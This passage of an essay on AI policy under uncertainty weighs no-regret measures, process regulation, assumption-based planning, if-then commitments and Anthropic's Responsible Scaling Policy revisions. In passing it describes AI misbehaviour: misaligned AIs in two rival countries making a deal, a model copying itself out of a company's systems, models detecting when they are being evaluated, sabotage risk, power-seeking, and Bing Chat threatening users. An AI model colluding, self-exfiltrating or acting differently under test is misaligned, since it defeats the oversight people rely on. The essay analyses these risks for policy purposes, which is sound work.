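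One remedy is to reserve precaution for catastrophes. If the worst result of a restriction is slower economic growth and the worst result of inaction is mass death, maximin clearly favors the restriction. The remedy fails if both options could end in catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that nonproliferation might make catastrophic risks worse. Policymakers then have to judge which route to catastrophe is more plausible, and maximin was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

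### Finding a step to interrupt

A rule prevents a harm by stopping at least one of the steps that lead to it. Its drafters can't choose which step to stop without some idea of how the harm would happen, and if they try to satisfy people with incompatible ideas about that, they may write a rule that stops none of the steps. This is a reason to name a scenario even if many people doubt it.

The AI Futures Project makes a version of this argument in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI with methods such as auditing, monitoring and ordinary computer security. The AI Futures Project accepts that these methods help while AI is roughly as capable as people are, but compares using them against a hostile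 superintelligence to using a secure web connection to keep out Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Ordinary computer security relies on some parts of the system, such as the spam filter, being on the user's side. Intelligence agencies can't assume this about their own staff, so they work hard to check their agents' loyalty. The corresponding work for AI is *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

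Whether a measure helps can depend on how the harm would come about. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to adopt AI, which makes sense against human hackers. The AI Futures Project replies that there is no defence if the defenders' AI is misaligned too. In the worst branch of its scenario, the United States and China use misaligned AIs to protect themselves from each other, and the two AIs make a deal. In that case, a government that had rushed to put AI in charge of its defences would have helped the attacker.

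The two groups' later joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, supports transparency about safety measures, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Most of these measures produce information. An audit can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone still needs the power to stop its use. The statement also urges people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to limit its power. However, the *AI 2027* group expects methods of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, so in its view the agreed measures may not stop the step it fears most.

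Yet a rule can also block a step that several mechanisms share. London's medical officers could support a constant water supply whether they blamed vapours or dirty water. Similarly, both groups in the joint statement oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons. That rule is specific, and it guards against an error-prone system as well as a scheming one, though it would not stop an AI that took control without anyone's permission. The groups also agree that governments should watch for very rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret, even though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence. So people can support a measure against a scenario they think unlikely, at least when the measure imposes little burden. The argument from fit is therefore strong against vague rules, but it doesn't show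 that a rule with wide support must be vague.

### If the risk turns out to be high

Another objection to the no-regret test is that it ignores a measure's benefits in the severe scenario. Suppose a measure costs *C*, brings ordinary benefits *B* whatever happens, and brings an extra benefit *S* if the severe scenario occurs, which has probability *p*. The measure is worth having if *B* + *pS* is greater than *C*. A government that adopts only measures that would be worthwhile at negligible risk requires *B* alone to cover *C*, however large *p* and *S* are. It would therefore reject a measure that costs $1 billion, brings $0.5 billion in ordinary benefits and would save $200 billion in the severe scenario, even though the expected net benefit at a probability of 3% is $5.5 billion. The measures it does adopt may work very well in a mild future but do far too little in a severe one.

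The AI Futures Project reads Narayanan and Kapoor as recommending, roughly, that we take the measures that help everyone and, where there is a trade-off, lean towards not worrying too much about existential risk. It objects that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain they were safe. Its main example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread and expected a disaster. The other pointed out that most of the world doesn't change very quickly most of the time, and thought the very bad scenarios were unlikely, though it couldn't say exactly why. The first camp was right, and by the time everyone could be sure of that, much of the opportunity to prepare had gone.

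The COVID example was chosen with hindsight. The reply itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, in which those who were alarmed were wrong, and defends the choice by saying that it recommends only using the best available judgement in each case. That is reasonable, but then we can learn little about AI from COVID. The example shows that a danger can be serious without proof, but not how often this happens.

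The reply is stronger where it questions the term "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor use it for a risk whose true level might be zero, and they say nuclear war is not speculative. The AI Futures Project points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters also differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project adds that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address. They could answer that their principle of legitimacy separates the two cases, but that argument is about liberty, not how speculative the risk is.

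Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, though not point by point, because they think the reply mostly doesn't address what they argued. In their view, AI does harm when people deploy it, and the limits on its power lie largely outside the system, where better technical design can't remove them. They therefore think society has many opportunities to intervene between a breakthrough and a disaster, and that measures at the deployment stage would be adequate. They warn that mixing the two accounts of how technology affects society may produce an inconsistent hodgepodge, but they think people who disagree about those accounts can still find common ground on policy. They also argue that even the measures everyone supports will be hard to carry out, and that governments that can't manage those have little hope of managing more radical ones.

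The practical point is a good reason to begin with the agreed measures, but not to stop there. The rest of the answer assumes that the normal-technology view is correct, and the objection is about what happens if it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that if so, it is more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. This makes the problem worse, because policies that all rely on slow deployment and external limits would fall short at the same time. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask policymakers to be readier to change course if AI's trajectory changes, which would help if the change were slow enough to notice and act on.

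In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies" and says it does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving the companies alone. It prefers rules for large companies and treaties between governments, which it thinks would reduce the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. If so, some measures against the severe scenario have larger ordinary benefits than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, and the no-regret test would exclude fewer of them.

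### Demands for evidence as a way to delay

Companies that profit from delay have often asked policymakers to wait for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes three arguments for waiting. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024, members of Congress wrote in a letter opposing California's AI safety bill that current evidence did not support such a precaution. The paper finds the same pattern in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer, where industry promoted biased science and then cited the resulting doubt as a reason to wait. It also quotes S. J. Green, who helped run such a campaign as head of research at British American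 Tobacco. After leaving the company, Green described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence on AI is biased too. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report explaining the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later read about. Some harms are also much harder to measure in a laboratory than others. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, which asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. They say that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Narayanan was not one of the five, and although an undisclosed interest is a reason to check an argument, it doesn't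 refute it.

Their proposal depends on a distinction between two types of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and *process* regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules reduce the ignorance.

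They list 15 objectives for such rules. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks and let outsiders do the same, report serious incidents, and document their security and shutdown procedures. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, which would discourage careless paperwork. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the objectives and the United States one.

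Casper and colleagues argue that these rules would add little burden because leading developers have already promised to meet the most demanding ones. If the information the rules produce persuades lawmakers to regulate more heavily, they say, evidence-based policy is working as it should. They are less convincing when they call the harm from requiring some companies to do unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, since they don't estimate the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour "evidence-seeking" policies. People can therefore accept this part of the case for acting early without accepting a particular scenario, but it doesn't justify a ban.

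### When the mechanism is unknown

The history of tobacco and fossil fuels would support stronger conclusions if AI were a similar case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written after the governor vetoed the state's AI safety bill, draws on that history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies had documented the risks of climate change internally. In both cases, people inside the industry had evidence of harm that the public needed. The companies created part of the doubt themselves, so a government that waited for the doubt to clear before acting was depending on them to stop creating it.

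Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause human extinction. Researchers with no financial stake also disagree about the risk, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds that disputes about existential risk from AI are mainly about causes and predictions, not about which outcomes people want. Some AI executives also describe the danger in stronger terms than many independent experts do, whereas tobacco companies played down the danger of smoking. The similar wording of the three statements proves little, because an honest scientist describing weak evidence would sound much the same as a lobbyist pretending that strong evidence is weak. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings proved correct. To learn how much a demand for evidence should worry us, we would also need cases in which such a demand saved a government from a mistake.

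The comparison works much better for dangers that companies can test for themselves, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks or behaves differently when it detects a test. The California report cites evidence from 2025 that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. Developers know more about these dangers than the public does and have reasons to keep some of that knowledge private, whatever their executives say about extinction. The report recommends public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents. It presents these measures as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may prove unnecessary and waiting may leave society unprepared. The term comes from an international scientific assessment of AI safety.

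Process rules can't guarantee that evidence of an unknown mechanism will appear in time. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Partly because of those successes, engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth. A rule requiring only accident reports would not have revealed a problem with *Challenger* until it exploded, but one requiring that the warnings be shared with outsiders might have stopped the launch.

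## The case for building capacity and making rules conditional

A third view is that a government can leave the dispute about the danger open for now. It can prepare to act, decide in advance what evidence would make it act, and watch for that evidence.

### Planning around the assumptions

Dewar's assumption-based planning is a method for working out what to watch for. In a 1993 report for the US Army, Dewar and three RAND colleagues explain that military planners used to extrapolate current trends to a single most likely future, which stopped being reasonable after the Cold War. With assumption-based planning, they instead start from an existing plan and look for the assumptions that could make it fail. Unlike robust decision making, the method doesn't require a computer model. The five steps below apply it to the rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models, which is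 defended on the grounds that novices could use the models to make weapons.

1. List the assumptions. The rule assumes that the models help novices, that companies can keep unpublished weights secret, that no foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, and that officials can tell which models are the most capable.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period would make it false. Over five years, a theft of the weights or a foreign release is plausible, and either would leave the rule with little to protect.
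3. Choose signposts. One might be a foreign model, free to download, that matches the restricted ones on an agreed test.
4. Find *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more likely to hold. The government could set security standards for companies that store weights, or seek an agreement with other countries about releases.
5. Find *hedging actions*, which prepare for the assumption to fail. Planners imagine that the weights have already leaked and ask what they would wish they had done. They might require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders.

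Dewar illustrates the last two steps with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

Going through the steps shows how much the release rule depends on what thieves and foreign developers do, which is easy to miss in an argument about novices and viruses. It doesn't settle whether the rule is worth having. Finding a weak assumption is also of little use without time to act on it. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative.

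Dewar and colleagues also require that a signpost be unambiguous and not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. This is hard to meet for AI, because the companies that a trigger would restrict often run the tests themselves.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a programme for governments in a similar spirit. The two writers, from the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The published essay relies on four assumptions:

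- There is a real possibility that someone will develop *transformative AI* within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- It is profoundly uncertain what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how best to govern it.
- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
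- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until transformative AI exists.

In a preview of their essay, Winter and Bullock list a fifth: the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would give governments more information. Companies would report sensitive details to an agency and publish the less sensitive ones, and auditors would eventually check the companies' safety plans and compliance. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Employees could warn the government about a serious danger even if their company had broken no law. Governments would also test models, hire specialists, and write voluntary standards for securing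 model weights.

Two further measures would keep the law easy to change. First, agencies rather than legislatures would define which models a law covers. California's vetoed AI safety bill of 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Second, Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach.

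The programme is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should devote almost unlimited money and effort to it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could still be justified a thousand times over. For that to be true of a $1 billion measure, success would have to be worth $20 trillion. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but a slightly better-informed agency probably isn't. Elsewhere in the essay they doubt that the possibility of infinite harm has obvious implications for AI policy, and the same doubt applies to their own argument from enormous stakes.

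### What optimists and pessimists would be agreeing to

Winter and Bullock conclude in their preview that optimists and pessimists should agree on building capacity, even if they later disagree about how to use it. In the published essay, they contrast Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expects the American government to take over AI development in a new Manhattan Project, with Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer who wants to avoid that centralisation. They argue that both should want a government with good information and skilled staff. This is plausible, and the two groups behind the joint statement in *Asterisk* had already agreed on several of the same measures.

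Their assumptions are more open to dispute. They don't defend the first, but many sceptics can accept it because it requires only a "real possibility". How much to spend still depends on how large that possibility is. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer would reject the third assumption, because they want government to do little more than enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself. Winter and Bullock answer that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. That comparison works only if AI acquires military uses on that scale, so someone who doubts that AI will become so powerful need not accept it.

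The assumption about benefits is the most contested, and it still affects the argument even though it was removed from the list. The published essay favours the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. This supports holding back on restrictions but isn't needed to justify building capacity, so a pessimist can accept the case for building capacity and still reject the case for holding back. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) concedes that people who favour restrictions may find the programme insufficient, though still better than the status quo. The essay argues that they should support it anyway, because a treaty banning the most advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

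A pessimist could also use the fourth assumption to argue against the programme. If governments need years to build capacity, and transformative AI could arrive within those years, even a government that starts now may be too late, which would be a reason to slow AI development. Waiting can also remove options, since nobody can recall model weights once they are published.

### If-then commitments

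A government with the capacity to act still has to decide when to use it. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a way to decide beforehand. A developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if its model has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a *tripwire*. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A model with this ability would need protection against misuse and theft.

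Nobody can test directly for that tripwire, because that would involve making a weapon, so developers use easier tasks. A model that fails them is probably well short of the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not have the dangerous capability. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when a model appears from its test results to be near the tripwire.

Karnofsky thinks such a commitment could appeal to both sides of the dispute about timing. People who think the capability will arrive soon would expect strong safeguards soon, while people who think it will arrive much later or never would expect to pay for little more than testing. The hypothetical rule that costs $1 billion a year and would avert a loss of $200 billion illustrates when a conditional version would appeal to both sides. A worried person puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1%, and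 a doubtful person puts it at 0.1%. The conditional version costs $50 million a year for testing, plus the full $1 billion in any year when the trigger fires. In a year without danger, the trigger has a one-in-ten chance of firing anyway. The table gives the expected net benefit in millions of dollars a year.

| Policy | Worried person (1%) | Doubtful person (0.1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
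| Permanent rule | 1,000 | −800 |
| Conditional rule that catches 90% of dangers in time | 1,640 | 30 |
| Conditional rule that catches 50% of dangers in time | 850 | −50 |

If the trigger works well, both people prefer the conditional rule to the alternatives. If it catches only half of the dangers in time, the worried person would rather have a permanent rule and the doubtful person would rather have none. The worried person prefers the conditional rule only if the trigger catches at least about 58% of the dangers in time.

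Several companies had already adopted policies of this kind when Karnofsky wrote. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical and said it would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. Google DeepMind listed critical capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each level required. By early 2026 twelve companies had such policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

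Karnofsky presented the commitments as prototypes. He argued that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, so regulators would eventually have to enforce the ones that worked. A later Carnegie Endowment piece (2024) compares the commitments to a rough first version of a product that a company releases to learn from its faults, and warns against confusing this approach with traditional risk management.

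### Ambiguous triggers and late warnings

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, so it has the longest experience with one. The trigger had an effect. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards for some models. In a post explaining a major rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that having to meet this standard pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, at reasonable cost.

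But the company also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company adopted the safeguards for its own models as a precaution, which didn't require proof, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

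Any agency enforcing a conditional rule would face the same problem. If it acts on ambiguous results, it will have more false alarms, and if it waits for clear ones, it will miss more dangers. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up undetected. Monitoring the indicators also requires continuous funding and skilled staff, without which it becomes occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

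A wider buffer helps with late warnings, but it also applies the safeguards to harmless models more often, which brings the burden closer to that of a permanent rule. The difficulty is greater between countries. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would apply if-then commitments to states, and a critic replied that states would be racing to the brink and hoping they could stop. Karnofsky adds that if-then commitments aren't well suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, since there may be no single capability to test for.

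### Rewriting the threshold

A company that wrote its own trigger can also change it. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. On 14 May, it narrowed the security standard for that level, in a revision it called minor. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, or by any insider working for a foreign state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

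Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. One of its thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

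The rewrite also removed the company's commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic told *Business Insider* that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its own post, Anthropic adds that perhaps no single company can provide the strictest safeguards, and cites a RAND report for the claim that model weights can't currently be protected from the most capable states. Instead, Anthropic would publish regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals, and recommend the more demanding safeguards to the whole industry.

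Williams and Freund came to view the change fairly favourably. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They had never thought a pause likely, and the policy had always included an escape clause. The clause at first applied only in an extreme emergency, but the policy's second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They would rather a company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep, and they point out that Anthropic didn't lower its existing safeguards. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent.

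Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that other observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The argument continued in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding the company to the mast, and objected that a promise its maker can change at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky replied that the plan had always been to build support for regulation, and that earlier writing on the subject had discussed escape clauses. Both points are fair, because the Carnegie article did include such a clause and a reader of the original policy could reasonably have expected a pause.

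The timing doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic may have discovered that the threshold was badly designed, or it may have wanted to avoid the threshold's consequences. In either case, the company set the threshold, judged whether its models had reached it, and decided what would follow. Anthropic has kept changing its thresholds since. In April 2026 it clarified that the new research threshold referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, and in May it revised one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

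A law would prevent companies from rewriting their own obligations, but it could easily become outdated, as the cost threshold in California's bill would have. An agency that can update a rule quickly can also weaken it quickly. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests a compromise for public bodies that use AI, in which they would choose triggers in advance, let stricter controls take effect automatically, and review the arrangements every three or six months. This would make it harder to ignore a trigger under pressure, although Xavier does not test the idea.

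### Planning for prevention to fail

Even a clear trigger that fires on time may not be enough. Mengesha mainly criticizes the companies' frameworks for concentrating on preventing harm and including little about what should happen if prevention fails. Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's systems but can't improve itself further. The company, its cloud providers, power grid operators and the government would all have to respond, perhaps without knowing each other's plans. In Dewar's terms, the frameworks contain signposts and shaping actions but few hedging actions.

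Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Preparation benefits everyone, but the company that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players could cooperate to avoid a catastrophe, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the danger threshold was.

Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* as the remedy. A public authority would maintain a set of crisis scenarios, and each company, infrastructure operator and agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and exercises would test them. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met. The proposal draws on existing arrangements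 such as the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain health emergencies within a fixed time.

The registry would be useful even to people who disagree about how likely the scenarios are, because they only have to say what they would do in each one. But an organisation could file an impressive plan that it had no ability or intention to carry out, and Mengesha acknowledges that filed plans might create false confidence. Companies might also persuade the authority to leave out inconvenient scenarios. Nobody has yet tested whether the registry would improve a response to an AI emergency.

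### Capacity used for another purpose

A government may also use its new capacity in ways its designers never intended. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators with new tools might start imagining problems that call for them, and that a government might use its powers to punish opponents or entrench itself. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need to exclude an AI company from military supply chains or force it to change a dangerous model.

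They therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their programme and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. That supervision may be partisan. A reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission is no longer politically independent and that the president can remove its members at will. The reader doubted that such an agency could build the expert staff the programme needs.

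Powers to collect information and test models are harder to abuse than powers to ban models, which is a good reason to start with them. But once a conditional rule's condition is met, someone needs the power to enforce what the rule requires. A legislature that withholds this power for fear of abuse may leave the agency asking for new legislation in the middle of the emergency, while granting it in advance means trusting officials who may not yet be in office.

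## Whether several reasons are safer than one

Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project, and Winter and Bullock disagree about a great deal, but they all support audits and whistleblower protection, for more than one reason. A policy with several justifications is often safer than a policy with one, but it can also be more fragile.

### How far a policy is from break-even

The formula for the break-even probability given earlier took the loss that a policy would avert as a single number. Most policies prevent only part of a harm, so it helps to split that number in two. Let *p* be the probability of the scenario, *H* the harm it would do, *e* the share of that harm the policy would prevent, and *C* the policy's cost. Then

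net value = *p* × *e* × *H* − *C*,

and the break-even probability is *C*/(*eH*).

Suppose a policy costs 2 and would reduce a harm of 100 by a fifth. (The numbers in these worked examples are illustrative.) The policy breaks even if the probability of the harm is 2/20, or 0.1. Someone whose estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.15 should therefore still support the policy, but someone whose estimate falls from 0.12 to 0.06 should not.

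Evidence about *e* can weaken the case for the policy just as much. If the policy would prevent only a tenth of the harm, its break-even probability doubles to 0.2. A discovery that model weights leak easily could therefore weaken the case for limiting their release as much as a discovery that the models don't help novices, even if the leaks don't change anyone's forecast of the danger.

Now suppose the policy also brings a benefit of 1.5 whatever happens, perhaps because the tests it requires catch ordinary software faults. The uncertain benefit has to cover only the remaining 0.5 of the cost, so the break-even probability drops to 0.025. The person whose estimate fell to 0.06 would now keep the policy.

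The extra reason helped because its benefit was large compared with the cost. The number of reasons matters much less. Suppose two policies each cost 2. One has a single reason, with an expected benefit of 6. The other has three reasons, each with an expected benefit of 0.7, for a total of 2.1. If new evidence halves the benefit from the single reason, the first policy still has an expected benefit of 3. If new evidence halves the benefit from any one of the three reasons, the second policy's total falls to 1.75, which is less than its cost, so the second policy has three ways to fail. A supporter who says that a policy doesn't depend on any one argument should be able to show that it would still be worth its cost without that argument.

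### Chains and alternatives

A case for a policy may need all of its premises to be true, or only one of them. If it has four necessary premises, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability that they are all true is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the result.

The same arithmetic applies in court. In a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove a breach of duty, causation and damages. Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, point out that a plaintiff who proves each of these to a probability of 0.6 seems to have proved the whole claim to a probability of only 0.216. The plaintiff would win if the jury considered the elements one at a time but lose if it multiplied their probabilities. Likewise, a regulator who finds each step of a risk scenario more likely than not could act on a scenario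 that is unlikely as a whole.

Several independent reasons are safer than one when any of them would be enough to justify the policy. If three such reasons each have a probability of 0.3, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Halving the probability of one reason lowers that chance only to about 0.58. But if all three reasons depend on a single assumption with a probability of 0.3, and hold whenever it is true, the chance that at least one holds is just 0.3.

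Real cases usually lie between these extremes. Suppose the shared assumption has a probability of 0.6 and, if it is true, each of the three reasons independently has an even chance of holding. Each reason still has a probability of 0.3, but the chance that at least one holds is 0.53. Adding more reasons that depend on the same assumption could never raise that chance above 0.6.

| Case for the policy | Chance that it holds | After a doubt halves one premise or reason | After a doubt halves the shared assumption |
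| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four premises at 0.8, all needed | 0.41 | 0.20 | – |
| Three independent reasons at 0.3, one needed | 0.66 | 0.58 | – |
| Three reasons at 0.3, partly dependent on a shared assumption | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Three reasons that all hold or fail with one assumption | 0.30 | – | 0.15 |

Shared assumptions don't necessarily lower a policy's expected benefit. If each reason is a separate harm that the policy would reduce, the expected benefits add up whether or not the reasons tend to fail together. But the chance that the policy does no good at all is 0.34 if the three reasons are independent and 0.70 if they all depend on one assumption. A shared assumption also means that a single study can undermine much more of the case. An official deciding only whether to adopt a policy today could therefore ignore the correlation, but one who wants the policy to hold up against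 next year's evidence would have to consider it.

### Describing AI risk either way

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith divides the argument into a series of premises and puts the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. He warns that the result can depend on the number of premises. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each added premise tends to lower the total. But using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also treats these premise-based estimates as lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false.

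This leaves room to understate or overstate the risk. A sceptic who divides a scenario into ten premises and generously gives each a probability of 0.8 gets 0.11 for the whole scenario. A worried person who lists ten independent routes to disaster and modestly gives each a probability of 0.1 gets 0.65 for disaster by at least one of them. A reader who checked the individual estimates might find nothing wrong with either list.

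A valid chain of reasoning may still depend on one premise that is hard to defend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines *instrumental convergence*, roughly the thesis that AI agents with many different goals would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. It argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If that is right, the whole chain is poorly supported, however good its other premises are.

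The fear that people will misuse AI would be unaffected. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways. In four, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI intends the killing, and in the other nobody does. They observe that humanity has to prevent all five to survive, which is true by definition and doesn't show that any of them is likely.

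*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists four ways humanity might survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because of technical barriers or because people stop the research. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%.

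Here the optimist has several reasons, and they can share weaknesses too. Grossi's commentary *What are the odds?* (2025) argues that for someone with no grounds to favour one outcome over another, the links between these layers of protection make destruction more probable than it first appears. But the list may leave out some ways to survive, which would make the estimated probability of destruction too high. Anyone can describe the danger as a chain or as a set of alternatives, so the description alone can't show how fragile a policy is. That depends on which claims must be true for the policy to help.

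### Reasons that support different policies

A reason counts in favour of a policy only if it supports the policy as designed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and notes that these may have different causes and need different safeguards. Blocking an essential step on one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but claiming that overall risk has fallen requires examining the other pathways and any weaknesses they share. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that different survival stories call for different responses.

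In the formula, *e* therefore has a different value for each reason. Suppose three people want the government to act on AI, and it proposes to ban the publication of model weights, at a cost of 2. The first fears that strangers will misuse published models, and the ban would prevent 0.2 of that harm. The second fears that a company will lose control of a model inside its own data centre, and the ban would prevent none of that harm. The third fears that a few companies will become too powerful, and the ban would increase that harm by 0.1. If each danger has a probability of 0.15 and would do harm of 100, the ban's benefit is 3 for the first concern, 0 for the second and −1.5 for the third. After subtracting the cost, its net value is −0.5, whereas it would be 1 if misuse were the only concern.

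If the government adds a provision for each concern, each provision will have its own drawbacks, and the danger that justifies one may not help justify the others. A bill that limits releases, requires shutdown drills in data centres and strengthens competition law combines three policies, each with its own break-even probability.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

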